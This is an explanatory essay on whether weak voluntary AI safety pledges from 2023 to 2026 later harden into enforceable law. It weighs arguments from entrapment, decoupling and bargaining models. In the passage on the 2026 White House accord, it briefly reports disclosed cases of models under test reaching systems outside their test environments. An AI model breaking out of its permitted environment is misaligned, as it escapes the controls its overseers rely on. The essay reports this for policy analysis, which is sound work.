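# Seeking weak AI safety commitments now in hope of later enforcement

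## What the strategy is and which pledges it rests on

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company. Breaking one does not in itself carry a legal penalty or entitle a government to stop a model's release. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have pledged to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and let outsiders look for faults. Governments announced most of these pledges at summits and White House events.

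The ratchet strategy is to secure a weak commitment now, then tighten it step by step and make it enforceable later. Some people who want binding law have welcomed the pledges on this basis. When the first set appeared in July 2023, Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called it a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS, 2023). Others, who often want the same law, think the strategy defeats itself because a weak promise will use up the political will that a strong rule needs.

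### How the ratchet should work

The strategy is meant to work like a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but not back. First, a company signs a promise, which can be vague. Second, the promise is made specific with named tests, dates and thresholds, and an outsider checks whether the company kept it. Third, a legislature passes a statute that penalises a breach, or a regulator gains the power to punish one. Hardening is the change from a voluntary commitment to an enforceable rule. It is complete only when the penalty exists, so even a well-audited pledge remains voluntary without one.

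Much of the second step in AI has taken the form of frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

A company can loosen a voluntary promise as easily as it made it, so the strategy works like a ratchet only if outside pressure keeps the company from backing out. Some of that pressure may come from customers, investors and staff. Some may also come from the background threat, meaning the chance, as companies see it, that law will be imposed on them if they do not act voluntarily. A company that expects a harsh statute has a reason to make a promise and keep it, but that reason weakens if the company comes to see the statute as less likely.

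Critics of the strategy argue that pledges can weaken the expectation of later enforcement. Early pledges tend to be thin governance, meaning rules with little content, checking or penalty. A signing ceremony can still make them look adequate to the public, officials or courts, an effect called legitimation. If legislators then drop or weaken a bill, the pledges have forestalled the law. Forestalling reduces politicians' willingness to legislate at all, whereas federal preemption legally displaces US state law with federal law.

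The two sides also disagree about what happens inside a company after it makes a promise. Decoupling is the gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does in practice. For example, a restaurant owner might tape a temperature log to the fridge because her insurer likes to see one, while the cooks write "4°C" every evening without opening the door. Then a customer falls ill, and a new cook compares the log with the thermometer, which reads 9°C. The owner can hardly argue that temperature does not matter after displaying a month of signed entries, so she repairs the fridge and makes someone take real readings. Recoupling is when the gap closes in this way and a policy kept for show begins to constrain what people do.

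Supporters of the ratchet count on recoupling, in which a company's practice comes to match its written policy. The policy gives employees, journalists and later regulators something to measure the company against. Critics worry that until then it will reassure outsiders who might otherwise check, just as the full log gave the insurer no reason to send an inspector in the month before the customer fell ill.

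### Four pledges, 2023 to 2026

Seven companies made the first of the White House commitments in July 2023. The US privacy group EPIC, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises. The companies would:

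- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with help from outside experts, covering weapons, hacking and the capacity of models to copy themselves;
- work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to mark AI-generated audio and video;
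- publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders could hold a company to some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it "prioritises" a line of research. The companies presumably meant to build useful AI even without promising to. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they covered no released product on the day of the announcement.

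The 2023 text is the most explicit of the four about later law, though. In its preamble the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing AI's risks would take new laws and enforcement. The companies said only that they intended the promises to stand until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the pledge has no expiry date if those regulations never arrive. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Officials then described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection, one of the signatories, also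 called the July announcement a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

The commitments have no penalty of their own, but the law can still apply to them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. This route depends on a regulator choosing to bring a case under a general statute. It punishes the deception but does not require a company to make a promise or prevent it from withdrawing one.

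The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed up, including most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025 (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The organisations promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds.

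No sentence in the other three pledges is as strict as that one. But its force depends on who sets the thresholds, and under the Seoul text each company sets its own, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards suffice. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons, so it could rewrite an inconvenient threshold, explain why and still comply with the wording. Outside checking is optional, since companies must explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". They may also withhold details whose release would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, though they should share more with their home governments.

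Supporters of the ratchet could still point out that the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires thresholds definite enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed them. More organisations signed up later, and the UK government's page for the commitments lists them in an update of 7 February 2025. The commitments contain no statement that law should follow.

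The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a single page of text plus signatures, has circulated under two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. A wire story that reproduces much of the text, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, as did six executives: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

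Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits. It monitors its models during training and use for abilities in areas like hacking, biological weapons and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find. Recent incidents prompted the clause about break-ins. Mascellino noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases where models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

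This arrangement provides for much more checking than the 2023 commitments, under which outsiders tested models but nobody audited the company's controls. It is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because none of its four layers includes a threshold at which a company must hold a model back. The auditors report to the board, and no government office is part of the reporting chain.

Part of the ratchet's second step has followed quickly. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model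 safety’*). The original promise had no dates, so a supporter of the ratchet would welcome their addition within ten weeks. A company that misses the dates still faces no penalty under the accord.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, barely qualify as a pledge. They grew out of King Charles's September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland and later talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. They have no enforcement mechanism and no list of signatories (Faisal, 2026, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*), so it is hard to tell which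 company has promised what.

In the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the organisers said they did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for something firmer in the same announcement. He said engineers had to put the principles into practice, with someone accountable at each stage of a system's life and testing and monitoring throughout.

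| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 companies, then 8 more | 16 organisations, more by February 2025 | 6 companies and President Trump | No list |
| Main promise | Test, protect and report on new models | Publish a framework; hold back models whose risks stay above thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits | Ten general principles |
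| Deadline | None | AI summit in France, February 2025 | None in the text; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody named | The company, with optional outsiders | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Nobody named |
| Penalty of its own | None | None | None | None |
| Later tightening | "First step" towards binding obligations | Companies may revise their approach and must explain why | Codifying the steps "may make sense" | No regulatory system intended |

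The bottom row is awkward for the ratchet strategy because campaigners for binding law can find less to quote in the newest texts than in the oldest one. In 2023 the US government wrote that binding law was the goal. By 2026 the signatories of a White House pledge wrote only that law might make sense at some point. A change of administration probably explains much of the difference, and the wording of a pledge is weak evidence about what legislatures will do.

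### One accord, two readings

The dispute over the strategy was visible at the signing of the 2026 accord. At the White House, Trump told technology executives that the document was "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them that same day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

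Yet the signatories also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law or regulation at some later point, as quoted by webindia123. They said they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not anyone required them to.

Amodei, whom Basu described as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu interpreted Sacks's post as declaring the mission accomplished.

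Amodei and Sacks could both cite the same two sentences in support of their views. Someone who agrees with Amodei could argue that six companies have conceded in writing that these steps could one day be law, and that they will find it harder to tell Congress external audits are unworkable once they have paid for some. On Sacks's view, a statute would add little because the companies have promised to do the work regardless. The codification clause doesn't settle the disagreement, since it sets no date or triggering event and gives nobody the job of drafting the law.

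A law that follows a pledge does not show that the pledge helped produce it, because the same public alarm may have produced both. The test is whether a binding rule becomes more likely than it would have been had the companies promised nothing. Supporters of the strategy think it does. They expect governments that have obtained a promise to legislate sooner or more strictly on the same subject, often reusing its wording, and they expect less resistance from companies that already do the work. Critics think pledges make a binding rule less likely, because voters and legislators who have watched companies sign something will feel less need for a law. They expect any law that does pass to come later and require less.

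## The case that a weak promise grows stronger

AI safety writers set out much of the case for the ratchet strategy between September 2023 and the end of 2024, when frontier safety frameworks were new. The earliest frameworks were called responsible scaling policies. In these, a developer says it will pause if a model's dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, helped design responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), its staff hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the companies learned by trying to follow them. People writing standards and laws could eventually start from practices that companies had already tested. A month after publication, METR edited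 the page to clarify that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation, because some readers worried that others would think it did.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the policies' design, made the most direct prediction about law. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that companies' adoption of the policies would make effective regulation "easier rather than harder", and that he would have "significant reservations" if he believed the reverse. He expected the policies to show legislators what companies already did, make serious precautions look legitimate, and develop procedures that a regulator would need. He also thought a published policy would give critics something specific to attack, and hoped they would use its faults to argue for stricter legal requirements.

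Christiano said he was no expert on policy and was relying partly on his impression that better-informed people broadly agreed with him. He also thought that, in the settings where he had argued for voluntary policies, the most likely alternative was less action. If he was right about that, little would be lost by seeking pledges, since they can't crowd out a law that nobody was about to pass.

Holden Karnofsky (2023), who had spent months encouraging companies to adopt the policies, addressed the danger of complacency in *We're Not Ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and so had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause AI development under a global regulation. Since they did not, he hoped that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that certain test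 results would justify a pause. He expected this broader agreement to make well-enforced regulation easier to get.

Karnofsky accepted that governments might go no further than the companies' policies, or might copy them into law, but he thought this danger fairly small. He argued that if there is strong political support for rules well beyond what companies want, politicians will treat the industry's policy as a minimum, and that if there isn't, a voluntary promise to pause is still much better than nothing.

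This argument works only if the pledge does not reduce political support for binding rules. Suppose a legislature is ready to pass a strict bill in May, the companies announce a reassuring pledge in June, and by July the bill no longer has the votes to pass. The pledge is then better than no commitment at all, but it also prevented the stricter law. Critics of the scaling policies raised this worry, and Karnofsky's two cases do not resolve it.

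A year later he put rough dates on the process. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, described promises of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if they are not. In his example timeline, more institutions would publish such commitments over the next one to two years, and formal standards and outside audits would start to get more emphasis at about the end of that period. Policymakers could write regulations based on whatever had proved practical, perhaps "as soon as two or so years from now". In December 2024, his *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* made the same case for releasing early and improving later, as possibly the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

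Two years after that September paper came out, in September 2026, California had already passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the White House accord signed that month said only that codifying its steps "may make sense". The guess about audits was close, since the accord's signatories agreed to outside auditors. Carnegie Endowment's timeline for law was about when legislators would be *able* to act, so it is not refuted if Congress passes nothing. Karnofsky also warned that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

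These writers said less about why anyone would turn a promise into a rule. Political scientists and sociologists have studied some possible reasons, mostly in settings far from AI.

### Critics can quote the promise back

The eastward enlargement of the European Union is a well-studied case of a promise that required little of the members at first but much more later. In the early 1990s only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early, firm commitment to admit the former communist countries. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies, and France feared that influence would shift towards Germany. The applicants had little bargaining power because the EU accounted for roughly 40 to 65 percent of most of these countries' trade, while they made up no more than about 5 percent of its members' external trade.

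If the EU's members had followed only their interests, they would have offered the countries of central and eastern Europe trade and association agreements but not membership. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of these countries and began concrete negotiations with five. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) attributes this to what western leaders had been saying for forty years. They had described their community as a home for all of Europe's free peoples, and its founding treaty let "any European state" apply. During the Cold War, they could say this without having to admit the eastern countries, which were unable to apply.

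After 1989 the applicants and their supporters quoted those declarations back. A government that refused would have looked as if it had never meant them, which would have damaged its standing with the other members. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. In his view the opponents didn't change their minds, but they stopped objecting in public, and the policy went ahead.

The trap works only if the target endorsed the principle earlier and cares what the rest of the group thinks of it. The principle must also be clear, or the target can reinterpret it, deny that it applies or bring up a competing principle. The original endorsement need not have been sincere, which is why the idea appeals to people who doubt that companies mean what they sign.

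A company that signed the Seoul commitments might send a lobbyist to oppose a bill requiring safety thresholds. A senator could read out the company's promise to hold back models that are too risky, then ask which part the company now rejects. The lobbyist could still haggle over definitions and dates, but would struggle to argue that thresholds are a bad idea. If entrapment were happening in AI, signatories would stop opposing the principle of a rule while similar companies that had not signed continued to oppose it. A signatory could still escape by rewriting its own thresholds, as the Seoul text allows.

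Someone also has to do the quoting. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink dealt with this part of the process in a model of how repressive governments come to respect human rights, which they published in 1999. As Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview* (2013), restated it, the model has five stages:

- **Repression.** The government abuses people and keeps information from getting out.
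- **Denial.** Campaigners document the abuse, and officials reject outsiders' right to judge.
- **Tactical concessions.** The government frees a few prisoners or signs a treaty to get critics off its back.
- **Prescriptive status.** It accepts the norm as valid, writes it into domestic law and sets up bodies to enforce it.
- **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Its conduct changes and stays changed.

A voluntary AI pledge would be a tactical concession, and it would harden by moving to prescriptive status. Governments believe they give up little by making such concessions, but the concessions help domestic campaigners organise and then ask for more. The researchers compared successes, such as Chile, South Africa and Poland, with harder cases, such as Guatemala, Kenya and Indonesia. They found the concession stage especially precarious because a government that faces a growing movement may concede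 more or crack down.

Risse and Ropp also accept that signing a treaty does not by itself lead to compliance. States needed continuous pressure from local groups and from abroad to move through the later stages. An AI pledge that followed this path would create a larger and better-organised set of watchdogs, who would cite the pledge when demanding a law. If fewer people checked on a company after it signed, the model would give no reason to expect the pledge to grow stronger.

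One of the best objections comes from Risse himself. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), a collection of short essays on Schimmelfennig's theory, he wrote that nobody can entrap an actor who has no reputation to lose with the group. The EU kept reminding Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, of his country's commitments to the rule of law, "to no avail". Appeals to shared values also failed to move Hungary or Türkiye when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, and in Risse's account the eventual deals were purely transactional. Türkiye's bid for EU membership is another awkward case for the theory. *The EU’s Rhetorical Entrapment in Enlargement Reconsidered* (2012) examines why decades of declared European openness did not lead to membership.

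Schimmelfennig replied in the same collection that the theory never covered every actor, and that shaming depends on how committed the target is to the community. He added that governments under strong pressure from voters are harder to shame. In the 1990s ministers could give way on enlargement without much fear of losing an election over it. An AI company under pressure from investors to release a model has less freedom to give way. It probably cares about its reputation among customers and recruits, but they may never have read the pledge.

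The evidence for the original case has a gap too. Schimmelfennig acknowledged that he could not show directly what the opponents were thinking, and that the main sign of the effect was the absence of open objections. A company that stays quiet about a bill may feel trapped by its promises, or it may expect the bill to fail even if it says nothing.

### Staff come to expect what the company announced

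A promise can also influence people inside the organisation. For example, a chief executive announces that the company will test every model for dangerous abilities, and some employees believe it. When a launch approaches and the tests haven't happened, those employees ask why, and their manager has to either make time for the tests or explain why they haven't been done.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study corporate communication, call such announcements aspirational talk. They argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between a company's words and its conduct on corporate social responsibility (CSR) is not necessarily bad, because it can prompt the company to improve even if it never fully lives up to its words. Lisa Koep interviewed people who run CSR programmes in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive told her that public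 statements serve as a "commitment device", according to a summary by Emerald Publishing.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen were more careful in a later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), which starts from the philosopher John Austin's observation that some statements are themselves actions. A priest, for example, marries a couple by pronouncing them married. A company that promises to become safer has also acted, but what follows depends on listeners it doesn't control, who may press for action, reinterpret the promise or forget it. *Talk-action Dynamics* criticizes scholars who stress that talk *is* action for neglecting the difficult stretch between a promise and its fulfilment.

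Banking provides some evidence of that stretch. The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard under which banks assess the environmental and social effects of large projects before financing them. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, interviewed people involved and read public documents to see how accounts of the standard changed over time. At first, some people described the standard as a clear success because so many banks had signed it, while others, mostly critics, said signing had changed little about how banks lent.

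Over time, a third story replaced both. Banks began to say they were gradually putting the principles into practice, indirectly admitting that they had not done so yet. The authors call this creeping commitment. In their view, critics' complaints pushed the banks into promising corrective measures, and by making these promises the banks in effect took on a stronger obligation. If that is right, decoupling is temporary.

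Haack and colleagues call the evidence tentative, and there is reason for more caution because their study follows what people said about the standard. A bank that is stalling says "we are on a journey", just as a slowly reforming one does. Campaigners were unimpressed by later versions of the principles. BankTrack, a group that monitors banks, complained that the draft of the third version came seven years after the second, and that the banks were still financing tar sands and Arctic drilling. A critic quoted by the Law Gazette said the fourth still lacked a clear commitment to indigenous peoples' right to refuse consent. The principles did change over several revisions, but slowly.

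Talk without action may also make people disengage. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) sets out a theory in which employees first pay attention to a lofty statement and scrutinise it. If managers keep repeating it while practice stays the same, the tension grows until the employees disengage, and the company loses the people who were supposed to hold it to its word.

A useful test of whether a safety framework has taken hold at an AI company is how managers respond when an employee cites it against a release date. If it has, they treat this as a normal objection, and some launches slip. If talk has replaced action, staff will learn that citing the framework doesn't change decisions, and they will stop. The two kinds of company can look much alike from outside for a year or so, because both keep publishing ambitious documents.

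### Someone is hired to carry it out

Employees' expectations are diffuse, so a pledge has a more reliable advocate when the company makes it somebody's job and that person takes the wording literally.

The best description of this is *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), for which the sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long subscribed to "accountability" in principle, while its teachers ran their classrooms much as they saw fit. Then a new principal set out to enforce it by monitoring classrooms and pressing teachers to follow common standards. Hallett named this process recoupling.

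The teachers called the result "turmoil". They had lost familiar routines, much of their autonomy, and their settled sense of what it meant to do the job well. Many resented the principal. The upheaval came from somebody enforcing an existing policy that had seemed harmless for years, much as the new cook did with the temperature log.

A safety framework can create jobs for people who then have a professional interest in its survival. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the safeguards its own policy required for more dangerous models. People hired for that purpose also know where practice falls short of the policy. But Anthropic's statement doesn't show whether the new staff can stop a launch.

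Hallett's study suggests that conflict among staff is better evidence than safety headcount that a company's practice is coming into line with its promises. If this were happening at an AI developer, staff would argue over whether a test was thorough enough, product teams would complain about delays, and some people might leave angry. If a new head of safety inconveniences nobody, the appointment is probably not changing much.

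However, a company can also close the gap between policy and practice by changing the policy. The executives of an AI company wrote their safety framework and can rewrite it, whereas the principal could not abolish accountability, which was public policy well beyond her school. When a literal-minded employee shows that the company is about to breach its framework, the executives can delay the model or amend the document, but only the delay makes anyone safer. This route therefore needs something that discourages the executives from amending it, such as a board that has to approve changes or outsiders who will notice them. The evidence for this route also comes from a single school, where the person who enforced the rule ran the organisation. A mid-level manager who tried the same thing might lose the argument.

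### Lawmakers inherit drafts, tests and people

The routes described so far all depend on a company's conduct. Pledges might also help to produce law, even if companies keep them badly, because they leave behind material that lawmakers can use.

A legislator who wants to ban the release of "dangerous" models has to define "dangerous." Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment paper shows how much detail that takes. His threshold is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He specifies that the person has a college education but no deep expertise, has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and would have, for instance, a more than 10 percent chance of succeeding with the model's help.

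Somebody then has to test whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would be to give volunteers the model and see whether they can build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert play a future model over a chat service, to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common option at the time was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, and to conclude that a model that did badly was still far from the threshold.

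Voluntary frameworks let several companies try out such choices at once. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one. OpenAI and Anthropic tied specific safeguards to levels of ability, while Google DeepMind listed both but left itself to match them case by case. Its framework and Anthropic's both drew on guidelines for protecting model weights from RAND, a research organisation. Anyone drafting a bill could compare the frameworks to see what companies had found feasible and where they had kept discretion.

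METR expected the people who had run these tests to be as useful as the documents, since a new regulator would need "people to hire" with that experience. This helps only if companies publish what they do and someone in government already wants a law, because the material makes a law easier to write but doesn't give anyone a reason to vote for it.

This route is the easiest to check because borrowing leaves evidence. Bills would use the frameworks' terms and structure, cite their tests, and name their safeguards as a baseline, and regulators would hire from company safety teams. Even so, a determined legislature could have commissioned the same work from academics, though probably more slowly.

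A ready-made draft also carries its authors' preferences. Companies choose thresholds they can accept, and a busy legislator may copy them into law. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves, but it could only hope they would succeed. One reader who replied to Christiano's post feared that Anthropic and others would instead lobby governments to enforce a framework they had invented, and so escape more established kinds of oversight. The drafts may also be poor. Karnofsky expected that many tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and he thought it was too early in 2024 for governments to require any specific set of commitments.

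### Companies that pay for safety want rivals to pay too

A company that keeps an expensive promise is at a disadvantage against competitors that made none, so it may ask for a law that binds everyone. Its lobbyists would be valuable allies, since legislators often hear from an industry only when it wants to block a bill.

METR included a version of this in its advice. A company might fear that reckless rivals would overtake it during a pause, so METR suggested a clause that would let the company continue in some scenarios. Before using the clause, the company would have to exhaust its other options, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

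Whether a company would rather lobby for a law that binds every developer or drop its pledge depends on the costs. In a hypothetical case, keeping the pledge costs a developer $40 million a year relative to its rivals, and the law would remove that disadvantage. Lobbying costs $10 million and has an even chance of success. The company then loses $40 million if it stays silent, but an average of $30 million if it lobbies ($10 million plus half of $40 million). If breaking the pledge would do less than $30 million of damage to the company's reputation, dropping it is cheaper than either. And if the chance of success falls to one in five, lobbying costs $42 million on average, which is more than staying silent.

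The arithmetic is crude, but it shows that this route depends on the others. A company has a motive to seek a law only if its promise costs real money and it can't easily abandon it, which takes critics who will quote the promise or staff who will resist its removal. A vague pledge costs nothing, so it creates no such motive. The escape clauses that METR and Karnofsky recommended also weaken the motive. They keep careful companies from falling behind, but they make it easier for a company to drop its promise without having won a law.

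If the mechanism were operating, signatories would spend money and call in political favours to help pass bills that cover their competitors. Endorsing a bill that requires only what the company already does is weaker evidence, because the company may want its rivals bound or may just want a mild law in place before somebody proposes a harsher one. These motives would lead to different responses if legislators proposed something more burdensome than the company's current practice, such as a government inspector with the power to delay a release. A company that mainly wants fair competition should be able to accept the inspector as long as its rivals get one too.

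## The case that a weak promise keeps stronger rules away

A legislator choosing between a bill with a government inspector and a bill that copies the companies' own policies needs to know how much risk each would leave. Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies when the first responsible scaling policies came out, doubted that legislators could tell. In an October 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he predicted that AI companies would push for a weak version of the policies. He thought policymakers would probably accept it, because it differed from a strong version in technical details and seemed to offer safety without slowing progress.

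His main complaint was that the policies never quantified acceptable risk. US nuclear regulators require reactor designs to limit core damage to a theoretical once in 10,000 years. In its policy, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that a model at its third danger level could get past simple security measures and steal its own weights. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, so if the theft happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

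Campos also doubted supporters who told him that this was only the first version and that later ones would be more ambitious. He said he would like to see evidence of that happening within five years in any industry. He could think of fields such as aviation where it had happened, but only over decades and after repeated crashes.

He wanted companies to call the policies "voluntary safety commitments", admit that they could not show the measures were sufficient, and point readers to a second document listing rules that would be. He didn't ask them to scrap the policies. A pledge with that label would do much less to make weak governance look adequate.

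One commenter found the post frustrating because nearly everyone already agreed that the policies were insufficient. The commenter thought the real disagreement was whether writing them into law early would make better rules easier to get later. They believed it would, and expected new chances to legislate "in rapid succession" as AI's economic impact grew. Campos, who gave this point only a short passage, differed mainly in saying there was too little time left to keep updating regulations.

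That autumn, some campaigners for a halt to AI development also objected that safety researchers who privately wanted a pause were publicly praising scaling policies, which misled politicians about what the researchers thought necessary. If they were right, a pledge can weaken the demand for law among the people best placed to call for it.

### Why a policy on paper can be enough

Hallett's study of the school principal built on the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's theory of why outsiders accept a policy without looking at the work behind it. In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because society regards them as signs of a well-run organisation. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money and staff, whether or not they improve the work.

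Following such procedures strictly can interfere with the work, so the organisation decouples the two. It keeps inspections light and measures activity instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it has treated rather than those it has cured. Managers and outsiders still assume that everyone is acting in good faith. This needn't involve fraud, and many people inside the organisation may sincerely believe in the procedures.

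An AI company run this way would have a safety framework, a committee and a long report for every model. A minister's adviser could confirm in an afternoon that all of these existed, but not whether the tests in the report would have caught a dangerous model. Outsiders would then decide whether to demand a law based on the documents, even if the tests were inadequate.

Meyer and Rowan explain how a thin policy can satisfy people, but not how much law it displaces. Economists' models of bargaining between polluters and governments can help answer that question.

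### What a company will accept to avoid a law

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A government wants a company to pollute less. It can try to pass a law, which will succeed with probability *p* (the background threat), or it can drop the bill and settle for a voluntary standard. The company accepts a voluntary standard if meeting it costs no more than *p* times the cost of meeting the law.

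Suppose the standard is how many weeks an AI company lets outsiders test a model before release. Testing for *a* weeks costs the company *a*² million dollars, so each extra week costs more than the last. A bill before the legislature would require ten weeks, at a cost of $100 million.

If the bill has a one-in-five chance of passing, the company loses an average of $20 million by refusing to deal. It will therefore accept any voluntary standard that costs no more than that, which sets the limit at about 4.5 weeks (the square root of 20). If the bill has an even chance, the average loss is $50 million and the limit rises to about 7.1 weeks.

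These are the most the company would accept, but it may be able to offer less. A one-in-five chance of ten weeks averages out to two weeks, so a regulator who cares only about the average would be no worse off accepting an offer of two. If the company holds all the bargaining power, it offers two weeks and pays $4 million instead of an expected $20 million. If the chance of ten weeks is one in two, it offers five.

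Both sides can gain because accepting a guaranteed two weeks costs the company much less than risking ten. Segerson and Miceli found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single company, and that the agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass. An agreement is harder to reach with several companies, since each wants its rivals to pay for the promise that prevents the law. A regulator may also accept less than two weeks to avoid fighting for the bill.

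So far this is an argument for taking the threat seriously, and most supporters of the ratchet would agree with it. But *p* is constant in this model, whereas critics of pledges think that signing one lowers *p*.

### When the pledge lowers the threat

In Fleckinger and Glachant's (2010) *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the regulator decides how hard to push for legislation. Producing evidence and persuading legislators takes effort, and each further increase in the chance of success takes more effort than the last. The regulator keeps pushing until a further increase isn't worth the extra effort.

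Suppose that securing a chance *p* of passing the ten-week bill takes effort that the regulator values at 10*p*² weeks of testing. If companies currently do no testing, the law would add ten weeks, and the regulator does best by pushing until the bill has an even chance of passing. If companies already test for five weeks, the law would add only five more, and the regulator does best by stopping at a one-in-four chance. It turns to other work because it has less to gain, not because anyone has fooled it.

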